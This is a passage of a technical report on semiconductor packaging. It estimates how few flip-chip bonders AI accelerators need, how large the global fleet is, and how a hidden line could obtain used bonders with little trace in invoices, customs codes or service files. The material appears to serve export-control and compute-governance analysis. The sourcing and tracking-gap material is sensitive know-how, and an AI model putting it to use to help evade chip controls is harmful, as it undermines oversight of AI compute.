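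Chinese buyers were unimpressed by the 6000D at first. Reuters' sources in September 2025 described it as expensive for what it did, at around 50,000 yuan ($7,000). It trailed the RTX 5090 in tests, and smuggled 5090s cost less than half as much. Some buyers were also waiting for the H20, an older HBM chip with 4 TB/s of bandwidth. China's internet regulator then ordered large firms to cancel their purchases, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* suggests that official pressure may have been the real cause of the weak demand.

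Demand had picked up by late 2026. Chinese companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation processors in a year, mostly 6000Ds, RTX Pro 5000s and 5090s, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. Nvidia has discontinued the 6000D, and its market price in China has doubled, according to a Reuters source in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The same report puts Chinese orders for a similar card, the RTX Pro 5500, at more than six million, at about $11,400 each for the largest buyers. Nvidia cannot deliver nearly that many. Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a Bloomberg report that 700,000 are expected by the end of 2027.

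These purchases are the best available evidence that chips of this grade are useful, though the figures come from anonymous sources and buyers who expect a shortage tend to over-order. In 2025, when the companies could still hope for something better, they mostly declined to buy GDDR cards. They bought them in very large numbers once that hope faded, and an operator cut off from HBM would be in much the same position.

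### Model weights in on-chip memory

A processor can avoid external memory by storing the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) in SRAM, the fast memory on the logic die. The package then holds one die and needs no special wiring. The American company Groq designed its first chip this way, on a 14 nm process that was already several generations old. The chip has about 230 MB of SRAM, which it can read at up to 80 TB/s, ten times the memory bandwidth of a B200.

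The drawback of storing weights in SRAM is limited capacity. In TSMC's 5 nm process, a one-bit SRAM cell takes up about 0.021 µm². A model with 70 GB of weights has 560 billion bits to store, so the cells alone would cover about 11,800 mm², the area of about 14 of the largest dies a scanner can print. Real chips also need room for arithmetic and wiring. The same model would need 305 chips with 230 MB of SRAM each. A small model with 8 billion parameters, with weights compressed to 4 bits each, would need 18.

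This approach is a poor fit for an operator who has packaging machines but few dies, because it makes packaging easy but multiplies the number of dies needed. It would make more sense for someone who has plenty of dies from an older process and needs very fast answers.

### Several dies on an organic substrate

A package with several dies side by side can hold more silicon than a lithography scanner can print in one exposure. AMD has sold server processors built this way, on organic substrates, since 2017.

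UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express) is an open industry standard for the links between dies. It has a "standard package" version for organic substrates and an "advanced package" version for interposers and bridges. *UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Rea and Choudhary, 2025) gives the main parameters of each.

| | Standard package | Advanced package |
|---|---|---|
| Bump pitch | 100–130 µm | 25–55 µm |
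| Reach | under 25 mm | under 2 mm |
| Data wires in each cluster | 16 | 64 |
| Bandwidth per mm of die edge, at 4–32 Gb/s per wire | 28–224 GB/s | 165–1,317 GB/s |
| Bandwidth per mm of die edge, at 64 Gb/s per wire | 370 GB/s | 2,634 GB/s |
| Target energy per bit | 0.5–0.75 pJ | 0.25–0.5 pJ |

An ordinary reflow line can handle the pitch of the standard package. At the same speed per wire, the standard package has about a seventh of the advanced version's bandwidth, mainly because fewer wires fit along the edge. These figures are specification targets, and working chips can fall well short of them. *A 0.29 pJ/b 5.27 Tb/s/mm UCIe Advanced Package Link* describes links of both kinds on a 3 nm process. The link on an organic substrate carried 0.448 Tb/s (56 GB/s) per millimetre, and the link on a CoWoS interposer carried about 12 times as much.

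Along a 25 mm edge, the measured organic link would carry 1.4 TB/s, and a link at the specification's top speed would carry 9.25 TB/s. Nvidia joins the two dies of a B200 with a 10 TB/s link, which lets software treat them as a single processor. An organic link at 1.4 TB/s is too slow for that, but it is still about ten times as fast as a PCIe 5 slot, so dies within a package could share a model far more easily than separate cards can. Energy is not a major obstacle either, since carrying 9.25 TB/s at 0.75 pJ per bit takes about 55 W.

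Adding dies increases memory bandwidth only if each die has its own memory connections. Two dies with 512 GDDR wires each would have a combined 3.6 TB/s, but the board would need room for twice as many memory chips close to the package. Adding dies also increases assembly losses. If each die has a 95% chance of attaching properly, a four-die package works 81% of the time, and a bad joint under one die can waste the other three. The package also has more transistors, which matters under export rules based on transistor count.

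### HBM for organic substrates

The standards body JEDEC has tried to remove the interposer from HBM itself. In 2026 it published SPHBM4 (Standard Package High Bandwidth Memory). JEDEC's announcement describes a stack with the same memory dies as HBM4 but a different interface die at the bottom, which has 512 data wires in place of 2,048 and runs each of them four times as fast. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* gives the details that matter for packaging. The bump pitch is more than 90 µm, and the memory can be up to 20 mm from the processor. At the highest speed in the standard, one stack delivers

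512 × 46 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 2,944 GB/s

and at the lowest, 22.4 Gb/s per wire, it delivers 1,434 GB/s. Because the wires can be longer, they can fan out at an angle, and Donnelly estimates that three stacks can serve a 25 mm edge where ordinary HBM allows two. Six stacks along two edges would supply 8.6 TB/s even at the lowest speed, slightly more than a B200 has. An ordinary line could in principle attach the finished stacks much as it attaches other dies, so SPHBM4 could remove most of the memory handicap of a lower-grade package.

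The operator would still depend on HBM4 memory dies, which only a few companies can make. The interface die is also difficult, because it has to send 46 Gb/s down each wire, correct errors and tune every connection. Tom's Hardware considers it probably more expensive than the one in ordinary HBM4. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) adds that the conversion takes power and time, and that the package may need a substrate with a glass core. If it does, SPHBM4 would lose much of its appeal for an ordinary line, because ordinary lines work with organic cores. TrendForce described the timeline as unclear in July 2026, and no company is known to have shipped a product with SPHBM4. The question is worth revisiting in a few years, but SPHBM4 does not expand what a hidden line could make now.

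### How memory bandwidth limits speed

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token the processor has to read the weights from memory, because they are far too large to keep on the die. If a model is generating a single sequence, its speed is therefore at most

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each has 70 GB of weights. A bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s allows about 26 tokens a second, and 8 TB/s allows about 114.

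| Memory system | Bandwidth | Most tokens per second with 70 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 6000D | 1.4 TB/s | 20 |
| RTX Pro 6000 workstation card | 1.8 TB/s | 26 |
| H20 | 4.0 TB/s | 57 |
| Two SPHBM4 stacks at top speed | 5.9 TB/s | 84 |
| B200 | 8.0 TB/s | 114 |

Twenty tokens a second is faster than most people read, so a chat user might hardly notice the difference between 20 and 114. The difference matters more when a model generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Generating 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 42 minutes at 20 tokens a second and a little over 7 minutes at 114.

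Many newer models read only part of their weights for each token. Qwen3 235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion per token. At 8 bits each, that is 22 GB per token, so a card with 1.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth could reach 81 tokens a second. The whole model must still fit in memory, which would take three 96 GB cards. Such models suit GDDR cards fairly well, because they need plenty of memory but read little of it for each token.

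### Serving many requests at once

Operators avoid reading 70 GB for every token by processing sequences in batches. The processor reads each weight once and uses it for every sequence in the batch, so total output rises almost in proportion to the batch size until the arithmetic units are fully occupied. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts this point at about 214 operations per byte read for one version of Nvidia's H100. With 16-bit weights, each sequence needs about one operation per byte, so memory bandwidth remains the limit until a batch reaches a little over 200 sequences.

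A GDDR card has nearly the same balance between arithmetic and memory speed as a leading accelerator. The RTX Pro 6000 can perform about 2,000 trillion low-precision (4-bit) operations a second. Nvidia's headline number is twice that because it assumes that the processor can skip many zeros. The survey of accelerators puts the B200 at 9,000 to 10,000 trillion without skipping zeros, which makes it 4.5 to 5 times as fast in arithmetic. Its memory is about 4.5 times as fast. On paper, five RTX Pro 6000s match a B200 in both, but they can draw up to 3 kW, while a B200 draws about 1 kW.

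In practice a GDDR card often runs out of memory space before it can form a large batch. The model keeps notes on each sequence, called the key-value cache, so that it need not reprocess the earlier text for every new token. In a 70-billion-parameter model of the Llama 3 type, this cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, or 0.66 GB for a sequence of 2,000 tokens. With 70 GB of weights on a 96 GB card, only 26 GB remains for caches. The processor must also read all the caches in use at every step, so the time per step is at least

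t = (W + bK) ÷ B

where W is the size of the weights, b the number of sequences, K the cache for each and B the bandwidth. Filling the memory with sequences of 2,000 tokens gives these upper limits.

| Hardware | Sequences at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 96 GB GDDR card | 39 | 730 | 19 |
| Four such cards, each holding a quarter of the layers | 476 | 5,800 | 12 |
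| One B200 | 186 | 7,750 | 42 |

The B200 outperforms a single card by a factor of almost 11, far more than the difference in bandwidth alone would suggest, because the card has so little room for caches. Four cards that share one copy of the model recover most of that loss. They also put little load on PCIe. At each handover, one card sends the next about 16 kB per sequence, or 2 MB for a batch of 119, which takes about 0.03 ms over PCIe 5, compared with about 20 ms to read the memory.

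Real systems run well below such theoretical limits. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) reports 11,000 tokens a second for Llama-3-70B on eight B200s, or about 1,400 per processor. That test used 16-bit weights and split every layer across all eight processors, so it does not match the calculation exactly. But it shows how much software and communication can reduce speed, even on the best hardware.

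### Tests on linked cards

The two common ways to divide a model over several processors put very different loads on the link. In pipeline parallelism, each processor holds some of the layers and passes its result to the next processor, as in the four-card calculation. In tensor parallelism, every processor holds a slice of every layer, and they all work on the same token at once. This can speed up a single sequence, but the processors have to combine their partial results twice per layer before any of them can continue.

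*Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on two small desktop machines connected over a network, first with ordinary network software and then with RDMA, which lets one machine write directly into the other's memory. RDMA raised the peak output of tensor parallelism by a factor of 1.68 with 16-bit weights and 2.58 with 4-bit weights, but pipeline parallelism gained only 4 to 7%. Tensor parallelism needs 64 exchanges for each pass through this model, and the time saved on them accounted for most of the reduction in the delay before the first token. The exact ratios will not carry over to a server full of graphics cards, because these machines do not use GDDR and the link was not PCIe, but the mechanism will, since it depends on how often the processors have to wait for one another.

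*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compared one gaming card with two connected over PCIe under tensor parallelism. The second card raised output by a factor of 1.14 to 1.57, and the larger Gemma3-12B model gained the least. The paper attributes this small gain to memory bandwidth, which already limits that model on one card. That explanation is doubtful because a second card also doubles the total bandwidth, and communication over PCIe is a more likely cause. The paper found the second card more useful for its memory, which let the model handle texts of 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000.

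Small models gain little from being split across processors, even with NVLink. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, eight B200s produced 12 to 30% more output than one when they shared an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers recommend giving each processor its own copy of a small model when total output is the goal. Separate copies need no link between the cards, so a GDDR card loses nothing by lacking NVLink for this kind of work.

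Larger models need several cards, and servers without NVLink can run them. *PipeMax* (2026) tested offline work, where nobody is waiting for the answer, on servers with eight RTX 5090s or eight L20s, an older Nvidia GDDR card for data centres. The models included Llama 2 70B, whose weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits, more than four times the memory of a 5090.

### Work that suits GDDR cards

The lower grade is mostly an inconvenience for work made up of many separate tasks, such as classifying documents, writing synthetic training data and running large numbers of AI agents in parallel. The operator can add cards until total output is high enough, though this takes more power, floor space and maintenance.

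Reading a prompt suits these cards even better than writing an answer. The model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so it uses each weight thousands of times for each time it loads it from memory, and arithmetic becomes the limit on speed. In the tests on gaming cards, an RTX 5090 took 0.45 seconds to start answering a prompt with about 8,000 tokens of context. The Financial Times reports that Chinese companies use their GDDR cards for this step. A card that has read the prompt can pass the cache to an HBM machine, which writes the answer. For 8,000 tokens and a 70-billion-parameter model, the cache is about 2.6 GB and takes about 0.04 seconds to send over PCIe 5.

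The handicap is serious when one very large model has to answer quickly or process a very long text. At 100,000 tokens, the same model's cache grows to 33 GB, more than the space left on a 96 GB card. Spreading the model over more cards in a pipeline provides enough space, but it doesn't speed up a single sequence, because only one card works on it at a time. Tensor parallelism could speed it up, but PCIe slows that method the most. These limits would matter a lot to an operator who wanted the fastest possible research assistant, but might not matter to one who wanted ten thousand slower assistants.

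### Training

Recent tests of GDDR cards mostly measure how well they run models, so their training performance mainly has to be calculated. Training needs much more memory than inference. The usual method stores about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients (which record how each weight should change) and the optimiser's running averages. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1,120 GB, or twelve 96 GB cards, before counting any working space.

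If the cards share this data, each must collect the full set of weights from the others twice per training step and send out gradients once. At 16 bits, that is about 3 × 140 = 420 GB of traffic per card. This takes 6.6 seconds over PCIe 5, at 64 GB/s in each direction, compared with about half a second over NVLink at 900 GB/s.

The delay matters less when each card has more arithmetic to do in the meantime. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If a card sustains 250 trillion operations a second, about half its theoretical speed at 16 bits, then 16,000 tokens take it about 27 seconds, during which most of the communication can run in the background. With 1,000 cards, the whole batch would be 16 million tokens, as large as the biggest Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Larger batches bring diminishing returns, so an operator with 10,000 cards would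 have to keep the batch at that size and give each card about 1,600 tokens. The arithmetic would then take under 3 seconds while communication still took 6.6, so the cards would be idle most of the time.

The estimate assumes that links between servers are as fast as PCIe, which overstates the cards' performance because several cards often have to share one network connection. But it also understates their performance, because engineers can reduce the traffic by combining several ways of dividing a model. Methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo reduce it further by letting groups of cards train separately for hundreds of steps before they exchange results.

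Training at moderate scale therefore looks slow but feasible. A thousand cards running for 100 days at 250 trillion operations a second would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly seven times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. About 4,600 such cards could reach that threshold in 100 days if communication did not slow them down. Frontier training runs use far more computation, and at that scale the slow links would make the usual training methods nearly unworkable.

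## How large the fleet is and how little of it AI chips would need

No public count of installed flip-chip bonders seems to exist, but trade bodies' counts of packaging sites and research firms' estimates of yearly equipment sales together allow a rough estimate. The number of bonders that AI chips would need is easier to calculate, and it would be a small share of the fleet even if the fleet estimate were far off.

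### Packaging sites, machine makers and owners

SEMI and TechSearch International list more than 820 assembly and test sites worldwide in the July 2026 edition of their database, up from 750 a year earlier and 670 in 2024 (SEMI, 2026). Some of the increase probably comes from adding existing plants to the database rather than from new construction, since SEMI describes the largest gains, in China and Taiwan, as expanded coverage.

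SEMI sells its *Worldwide Assembly & Test Facility Database, 2026 Edition* (2026) for $11,000, or $8,200 to members. The fields listed on the product page include each site's owner, address, operating status, packaging types and markets, but not its number of machines. The database's researchers contact companies directly where they can and otherwise rely on websites and public disclosures. They could easily miss a plant whose owner wants no outside customers.

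SEMI's *New edition of database tracks 33% more facilities and highlights advanced packaging* (2024) gives a partial breakdown by region for the 2024 edition.

| Region | OSAT sites | Chip companies' own sites |
|---|---|---|
| China | more than 150 | about 45 |
| Taiwan | more than 130 | not given |
| Southeast Asia | more than 60 | more than 50 |
| Americas | not given | nearly 20 |
| Europe | not given | more than 12 |
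| World | 500 | 170 |

China had close to 30% of the sites. SEMI counted flip-chip bumping and assembly as advanced packaging, and more than 30% of sites worldwide offered some form of advanced packaging. If that share still holds, about 250 sites offer it today. Some of them do other kinds of advanced packaging and may own no flip-chip bonders, so the number of flip-chip plants is probably below 250. In the 2026 edition, more than 170 sites list AI and high-performance computing among their markets.

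A few companies make most of the accurate machines. Besi, citing TechInsights, says that from 2020 to 2024 it held 78 to 82% of the market each year for machines that place dies to within 7 µm. Other makers of bonding equipment include ASMPT of Singapore, Kulicke & Soffa, Toray Engineering and Yamaha's Shinkawa. Chinese makers are still small. They met less than 14% of China's demand for packaging equipment, according to *Advanced Packaging Fuels Transformation in Back-end Equipment*, a 2025 release from the French market research firm Yole Group.

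Ownership is much more dispersed. The biggest buyers are OSATs such as ASE, Amkor and China's JCET, and chipmakers such as TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Besi also lists as customers three smaller Chinese OSATs (Huatian, Tongfu and Forehope), the Malaysian OSAT Unisem, the car-chip maker Infineon, and electronics manufacturers such as Luxshare and LG Innotek. Besi sells several kinds of machine, so some of these customers may not own flip-chip bonders.

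### Estimating the number of bonders

The size of the fleet follows from how many machines are sold each year and how long they last:

fleet = (yearly sales ÷ price per machine) × service life

Yole Group's *Advanced packaging is the engine driving back‑end equipment growth* estimates flip-chip bonder sales at about $492 million in 2025 and projects $622 million for 2030. In January 2022, SemiAnalysis put the price of an advanced flip-chip placement machine at about $450,000. At that price, 2025 sales would equal roughly 1,100 new machines.

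All three inputs are uncertain. Simpler machines cost less than $450,000, and prices may have risen since 2022. Sales swing with the chip cycle, so one year is a poor guide to the previous ten or twenty. Besi's total revenue was 27% higher in 2021 than in 2025. Evidence on service life is thin. CAE Online's *Used DATACON / QUANTUM FC 8800 #9220589 for sale* describes a 2005 bonder, rated at up to 7,000 dies an hour, that has since sold, but it gives no sale date. The Moov listing of bonders from 2004 and 2005 suggests that some machines can still be sold after twenty years, though many others probably go out of use much sooner.

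The table combines assumptions that all push the result down, a middle set, and assumptions that all push it up.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly sales | $300 million | $400 million | $500 million |
| Average price | $600,000 | $450,000 | $350,000 |
| Machines sold per year | 500 | 890 | 1,430 |
| Service life | 8 years | 12 years | 20 years |
| Fleet | 4,000 | 10,700 | 28,600 |

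The true figure could lie outside even this range, partly because research firms define the market differently. Yole estimated the 2025 market for all packaging equipment at $6.9 billion, while TechInsights estimated it at $5.1 billion. TechInsights also estimated sales of $895 million for "advanced die placement" machines, a category that only partly overlaps with flip-chip bonders. If all of those sales were flip-chip bonders, the high case would rise to about 51,000 machines. Some machines sold under other names can also do flip-chip work. For example, according to SemiAnalysis, Intel has used thermocompression bonders on ordinary packages that did not need them.

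The number of packages the industry makes provides a separate check. TechInsights' *Why the Advanced Packaging Semiconductor Market No Longer Moves as One* forecasts 115 billion logic packages in 2026. The largest group is packages on substrates, which include both wire-bonded chips and flip chips. If half of all logic packages were flip chip, with one die each, they would require 57.5 billion placements. A bonder that places 3,000 dies an hour for 6,000 hours a year makes 18 million placements, so about 3,200 machines could make all of them.

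This check leaves out memory and other chips that also use flip chip, but half is probably a generous share for logic. It suggests the lower part of the range, unless a large part of the fleet is idle or very slow. Idle machines still count toward the installed base, so a fleet of 4,000 to 11,000 seems most likely. The comparisons below use 4,000 because a small fleet is a harder test of the claim that AI chips would need only a tiny part of it.

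Not all 4,000 machines could handle a large processor. A square die with the area of Nvidia's GB202 would measure about 27 mm on a side, which is too large for Besi's 20 mm model. The advX could take it, as could a Yamaha Motor bonder that accepts dies up to 30 mm. The number of installed machines that accept dies this large is unknown. If only a quarter did, the usable fleet in the low case would be 1,000 machines.

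There are far fewer of the newest kinds of bonder. By the end of 2025, Besi had received orders from 18 customers for just over 150 hybrid bonders, which join copper contacts directly without solder. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that Intel owned nearly 300 thermocompression machines and that a new plant in Malaysia would double that number. ASMPT believes it has the world's largest installed base of thermocompression machines. Because these newer machines have only a handful of suppliers and large buyers, a fairly complete list of them would be much easier to compile than one of ordinary flip-chip bonders.

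### Bonders for a million accelerators

The number of bonders needed for a given output is

bonders = packages × dies per package ÷ (dies per hour × working hours × yield)

Suppose a machine makes 500 good placements an hour, a deliberately low rate that already accounts for yield. Running 6,000 hours a year, or about two-thirds of the time, it would place 3 million dies. A million accelerators with one die each would take a third of those hours. With eight dies each, they would need 8 million placements, or about 2.7 machines.

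Makers quote much higher speeds. Yamaha Motor's *High-Speed & High-Accuracy Flip Chip Bonder YSB55w Specifications, External dimension* gives 13,000 dies an hour, including processing time. Kulicke & Soffa aimed to build a machine that could reach 15,000, according to an article in Chip Scale Review (2020). These are best-case figures. EPP Europe's *Flip chip bonder* describes an earlier Besi machine's 10,000 dies an hour as a "dry cycle" figure, which normally means that the machine ran without processing real product. Besi gives no separate speed for large dies on the advX.

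SemiAnalysis's range of 3,000 to 10,000 an hour covers advanced flip-chip placement in general. The lower end is the best available starting point for large dies, because they often go onto single substrates in trays, which requires more handling per die. The next table varies the speed from a tenth of that lower figure to about three times it, and assumes that 90% of placements succeed.

| Dies placed per hour | Bonders for a million one-die packages | Bonders for a million eight-die packages |
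|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.62 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 0.37 | 3.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

At 3,000 dies an hour, one machine could attach the dies for a million single-die accelerators in about 370 hours, or a little over two weeks of continuous running. Even at 300 dies an hour, it would finish within a year.

The formula underestimates the number of bonders needed for packages with several dies, where losses compound. With eight dies and a 90% chance of attaching each one properly, only 43% of packages work. At 300 dies an hour, a million good packages would then take 10.3 bonders rather than the formula's 4.9. Ten machines are still very few, but the operator would use up 18.6 million dies to get 8 million into working packages. Poor yield therefore wastes many dies long before it creates a shortage of bonders. With single-die packages, a very poor yield of 30% would mean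 attaching 3.3 million dies for every million accelerators, which two slow bonders could do.

A workshop that ran one shift on weekdays would operate about 2,000 hours a year instead of 6,000, so it would need three times as many machines for the same output. At 300 dies an hour and 90% yield, it would need about two bonders for a million single-die accelerators a year.

During the mining boom of 2017, Bitmain sold 1.62 million mining machines. If each held about 150 chips, an assumed figure, they required 243 million chip placements, a year's work for about 14 bonders at 3,000 placements an hour. This helps explain how OSATs could absorb the orders with the equipment they already had.

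Leading accelerators also need few bonders to attach the processor and the finished memory stacks. At the 500 to 1,000 dies an hour that SemiAnalysis gives for thermocompression, attaching eight dies in each of a million packages takes between 1.3 and 2.7 machines before rejects. Stacking the memory takes many more, because a million accelerators with eight HBM stacks of twelve dies each require 96 million placements, or 32 machines at 500 an hour. The number of bonders alone therefore cannot explain the shortage of CoWoS capacity.

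### Why testing takes the most equipment

A bonder spends about a second on each die, but several later steps take much longer. Published speeds for underfill and lid attachment on large processors are hard to find, so the times below are assumptions, and the last column shows the result if the true times are ten times as long. The bonding speed of 3,000 dies an hour comes from SemiAnalysis. All rows assume a million single-die accelerators a year, 6,000 working hours a year and no rejects.

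| Step | Equipment time per package | Machines or positions needed | Needed if the step takes ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonding | 1.2 seconds | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Underfill dispensing | 60 seconds | 2.8 | 28 |
| Underfill curing | 36 seconds (200 packages in an oven for 2 hours) | 1.7 | 17 |
| Lid attachment | 20 seconds | 0.9 | 9 |
| Ball attachment | 10 seconds | 0.5 | 5 |
| Final test | 10 minutes | 28 | 278 |

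The table omits the reflow oven because it is unlikely to limit output. SemiAnalysis describes these ovens as very cheap and able to keep up with many placement machines.

Underfill dispensing needs the most machines of any assembly step. The resin takes roughly 100 seconds to flow under a 25 mm die, but the dispenser can work on other packages while it flows, so each package probably takes about a minute of machine time. At that rate, three dispensers would be enough, compared with about five if each dispenser had to wait for the resin. In a package with several dies, each die may need its own line of resin. Eight dies at a minute each would require 22 dispensers.

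Testing is the bottleneck. Testing a million chips for ten minutes each takes about 167,000 hours, which requires 28 test positions. A position is one socket with its electronics and cooling, and a single tester may have several. The ten minutes is an assumption. *Heterogeneous integration at scale*, a presentation by a Yole analyst (Saroha 2026), gives no test time per chip, but it says that test times grow with the size and complexity of packages and that keeping chips cool during testing is increasingly difficult.

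A lower-grade package needs fewer tests. In the test sequences that Saroha compares, a package with an interposer needs extra tests on the interposer and on the partly assembled unit. A single processor on an organic substrate goes straight from wafer testing to assembly, then through burn-in, final test and a test in a working system.

Burn-in could need more positions than all the other steps combined. At a million chips a year, each hour of burn-in per chip requires about 167 positions, so a four-hour burn-in would require about 667. Burn-in equipment usually holds many chips at once, which reduces the number of machines, but each powerful chip still needs electricity and cooling.

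The chip industry spends about twice as much on test equipment as on assembly equipment, which reflects the burden of testing. An operator willing to lose some boards could skip burn-in and try the packages directly on their boards, which would require far fewer test positions.

The ranking is fairly robust to errors in the assumptions. Bonding would need as many machines as a ten-minute test only if the bonder placed just six dies an hour. Underfill could need as many as testing if dispensing took ten minutes rather than one. Even then, a million accelerators a year would need about 28 dispensers and 28 test positions, which is a modest factory for an industry with more than 820 sites.

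### The need compared with the fleet

Current accelerator output is hard to state in units because chip companies tend to report revenue. TechInsights gives a growth rate for graphics processors of 9.3% a year from 2025 to 2030, but not the number of units behind it. For a rough sense of scale, Chinese buyers reportedly bought more than a million of Nvidia's GDDR processors in a year and placed orders for more than six million of the RTX Pro 5500.

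The table applies the slowest bonding speed, 300 dies an hour at 90% yield, to three levels of output. It still uses the ten-minute test, with no rejects counted at that step.

| Accelerators per year | Bonders | Share of a fleet of 4,000 | Test positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.0008% | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 0.6 | 0.015% | 28 |
| 6 million | 3.7 | 0.09% | 167 |

In practice, an operator would need at least one whole bonder and would probably want a spare. At the slowest speed, one bonder could attach 50,000 dies in about eight days. It could attach 4,600 in 17 hours, enough for the number of RTX Pro 6000-class cards that could in theory perform 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

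Even if only 1,000 machines in the world accept large dies, bonding six million accelerators would need less than 0.4% of them. In the worst case above, where each package has eight dies, bonding runs at a tenth of the normal speed and more than half the packages fail, a million accelerators would need about 1% of these machines.

The small number of bonders needed matters more than the large size of the fleet. If the fleet were only 400 bonders, a single machine would still be enough for a million one-die accelerators, and its owner could be any of dozens of companies. But if a million accelerators took 1,000 bonders, then even with a fleet of 28,600, an operator would have to buy roughly a year's worth of the world's new machines or empty many existing plants. Suppliers would notice an order of that size, and other customers would notice the shortage.

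The sevenfold uncertainty about the fleet's size therefore does little to weaken the claim that a tiny part of it would be enough for AI chips. A registry that missed one bonder in a thousand would leave out four machines under the low estimate and about 29 under the high one. Even four could attach the dies for several million single-die accelerators a year.

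## The second-hand market and the supply of replacement machines

One or two bonders could attach the dies for a million single-die accelerators a year, so a buyer would need to find only one or two working machines of the right kind. Dealers and websites sell such machines openly, alongside other used factory equipment.

### From one factory to the next

A plant usually sells a bonder when it stops making a chip or switches to a faster model. Some chipmakers sell directly to the next owner. In March 2026, Infineon's *Semiconductor / Hybrid Assembly Equipment*, a page on the German chipmaker's surplus site, offered bonders, moulding presses, wafer mounters and marking machines. Most entries had no price, but an inspection machine for wire bonds was listed at €5,000 and a laser marker at €50,000. A new advanced flip-chip bonder costs around $450,000. Nobody seems to publish sales totals for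 used packaging equipment, so the size of the market is unknown.

Other machines are sold through brokers and online marketplaces. Moov offers inspection, appraisal, insurance and transport for the Datacon 8800 FC Quantum, an ordinary mass-reflow bonder. Some dealers also refurbish machines, which typically means cleaning them, replacing worn parts and recalibrating the cameras and moving axes. At the new site, technicians level the bonder, connect power, compressed air and vacuum, and run trial dies until the placements are accurate. The 2005 bonder in the CAE Online listing draws at most 7.6 kVA from a standard three-phase supply, so it needs no special power connection.

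Moulding presses are sold the same way, and Infineon's page listed thirteen. Reflow ovens are even easier to find second-hand, because circuit-board factories use them too.

### What the listings offer

Moov's *BESI / DATACON 2200 EVO* and *BESI / DATACON 8800 CHAMEO* each advertise a used bonder that is probably fairly typical. Bridge Tronic Global's *Esec 2100 FC Flip Chip Bonder* advertises one in much worse condition. The table also includes the 2005 machine.

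| Machine | Built | Listing | Stated accuracy | Stated flip-chip speed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datacon 2200 evo | 2013 | March 2026 | ±7 µm | 2,500 an hour | "Fully functional" in the description, "unknown" in the status field |
| Datacon 8800 Chameo | 2011 | November 2024 | ±6 µm | not stated | Unknown |
| Esec 2100 FC | 2010 | January 2023 | not stated | not stated | 28 parts missing |
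| Datacon 8800 FC Quantum | 2005 | undated, sold | not stated | 7,000 an hour | Sold with tooling and spares |

A lower-grade package needs less accuracy than the first two machines offer. An organic substrate has a bump pitch of at least 90 µm, so a 7 µm error is at most about 8% of the pitch, and molten solder can correct it. At its stated speed, the 2013 machine could place a million dies in 400 hours, though Besi's fastest current model is more than six times as fast. The Chameo model can also come with thermocompression and with equipment for bonding chips to wafers, but the listing does not show whether this machine has either.

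Die size is harder to judge from a listing, and none of these four gives a maximum. CAE Online's *Used DATACON / BESI 2100FC #9312392 for sale* describes a 2014 machine whose camera has a 9 mm square field of view at the bonding position. Many phone chips would fit in that view, but a 25 mm processor would not, so the machine would have to combine several images or use a different camera. Moov's *2100 FC hS* describes a later model in the same family as suitable for both FCCSP and FCBGA packages. A buyer or an inspector would have to examine the machine itself to find out how large a die it can handle.

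Some used machines are fairly new. Moov has also listed a 2200 evo built in 2023. Few machines seem to be on sale at any one time, though. CAE Online's *Used DATACON / BESI (Bonders) for sale* showed seven in September 2025, and some may have been unsuitable or broken. That is a tiny fraction of the whole fleet, but a hidden line would need only one or two machines.

### The records a sale leaves

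A bonder's manufacturer serial number is the best way to follow it from owner to owner, but sellers don't always publish it. Infineon's page has eight entries for one bonder model, the Esec 2007 (Esec is now a Besi brand). Five include a serial number, and two of those numbers are the same, so the page probably lists one machine twice. The page also files all eight under flip-chip bonders, although the descriptions call most of them simply die bonders. A count based on such pages could get both the number and the type of machines wrong.

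The invoice lists the buyer and seller, and both normally keep it for their accounts and taxes. It may not include the machine's destination. If a dealer buys a bonder to resell, the invoice lists the dealer as the buyer, even if the machine never leaves the warehouse. When the dealer resells it, a second invoice records the next owner, but the original seller has no reason to see that invoice.

A sale across a border also produces a customs declaration. Wove, a commercial tariff guide, places die bonders under the American code 8486.40.0020. The first six digits are the same in most countries, and the last four are specific to the United States. The code identifies only the type of machine, so customs statistics can show that die bonders entered a country but do not distinguish flip-chip bonders from those that mount dies face up. The documents supporting a declaration may give the model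 and serial number. A sale within one country produces no customs record.

An export licence would contain more information, including the final user and the intended use. But exporters apply for one only where the rules require it, and the rules seldom require one for ordinary bonders.

The maker's service file may be the most useful record. It lists who first bought the machine, where the maker's engineers installed it and which options it had. If a later owner orders parts or asks for a repair, the maker can learn where the machine is now. But if the owner uses an independent technician, the file may still list a factory that sold the machine ten years ago.

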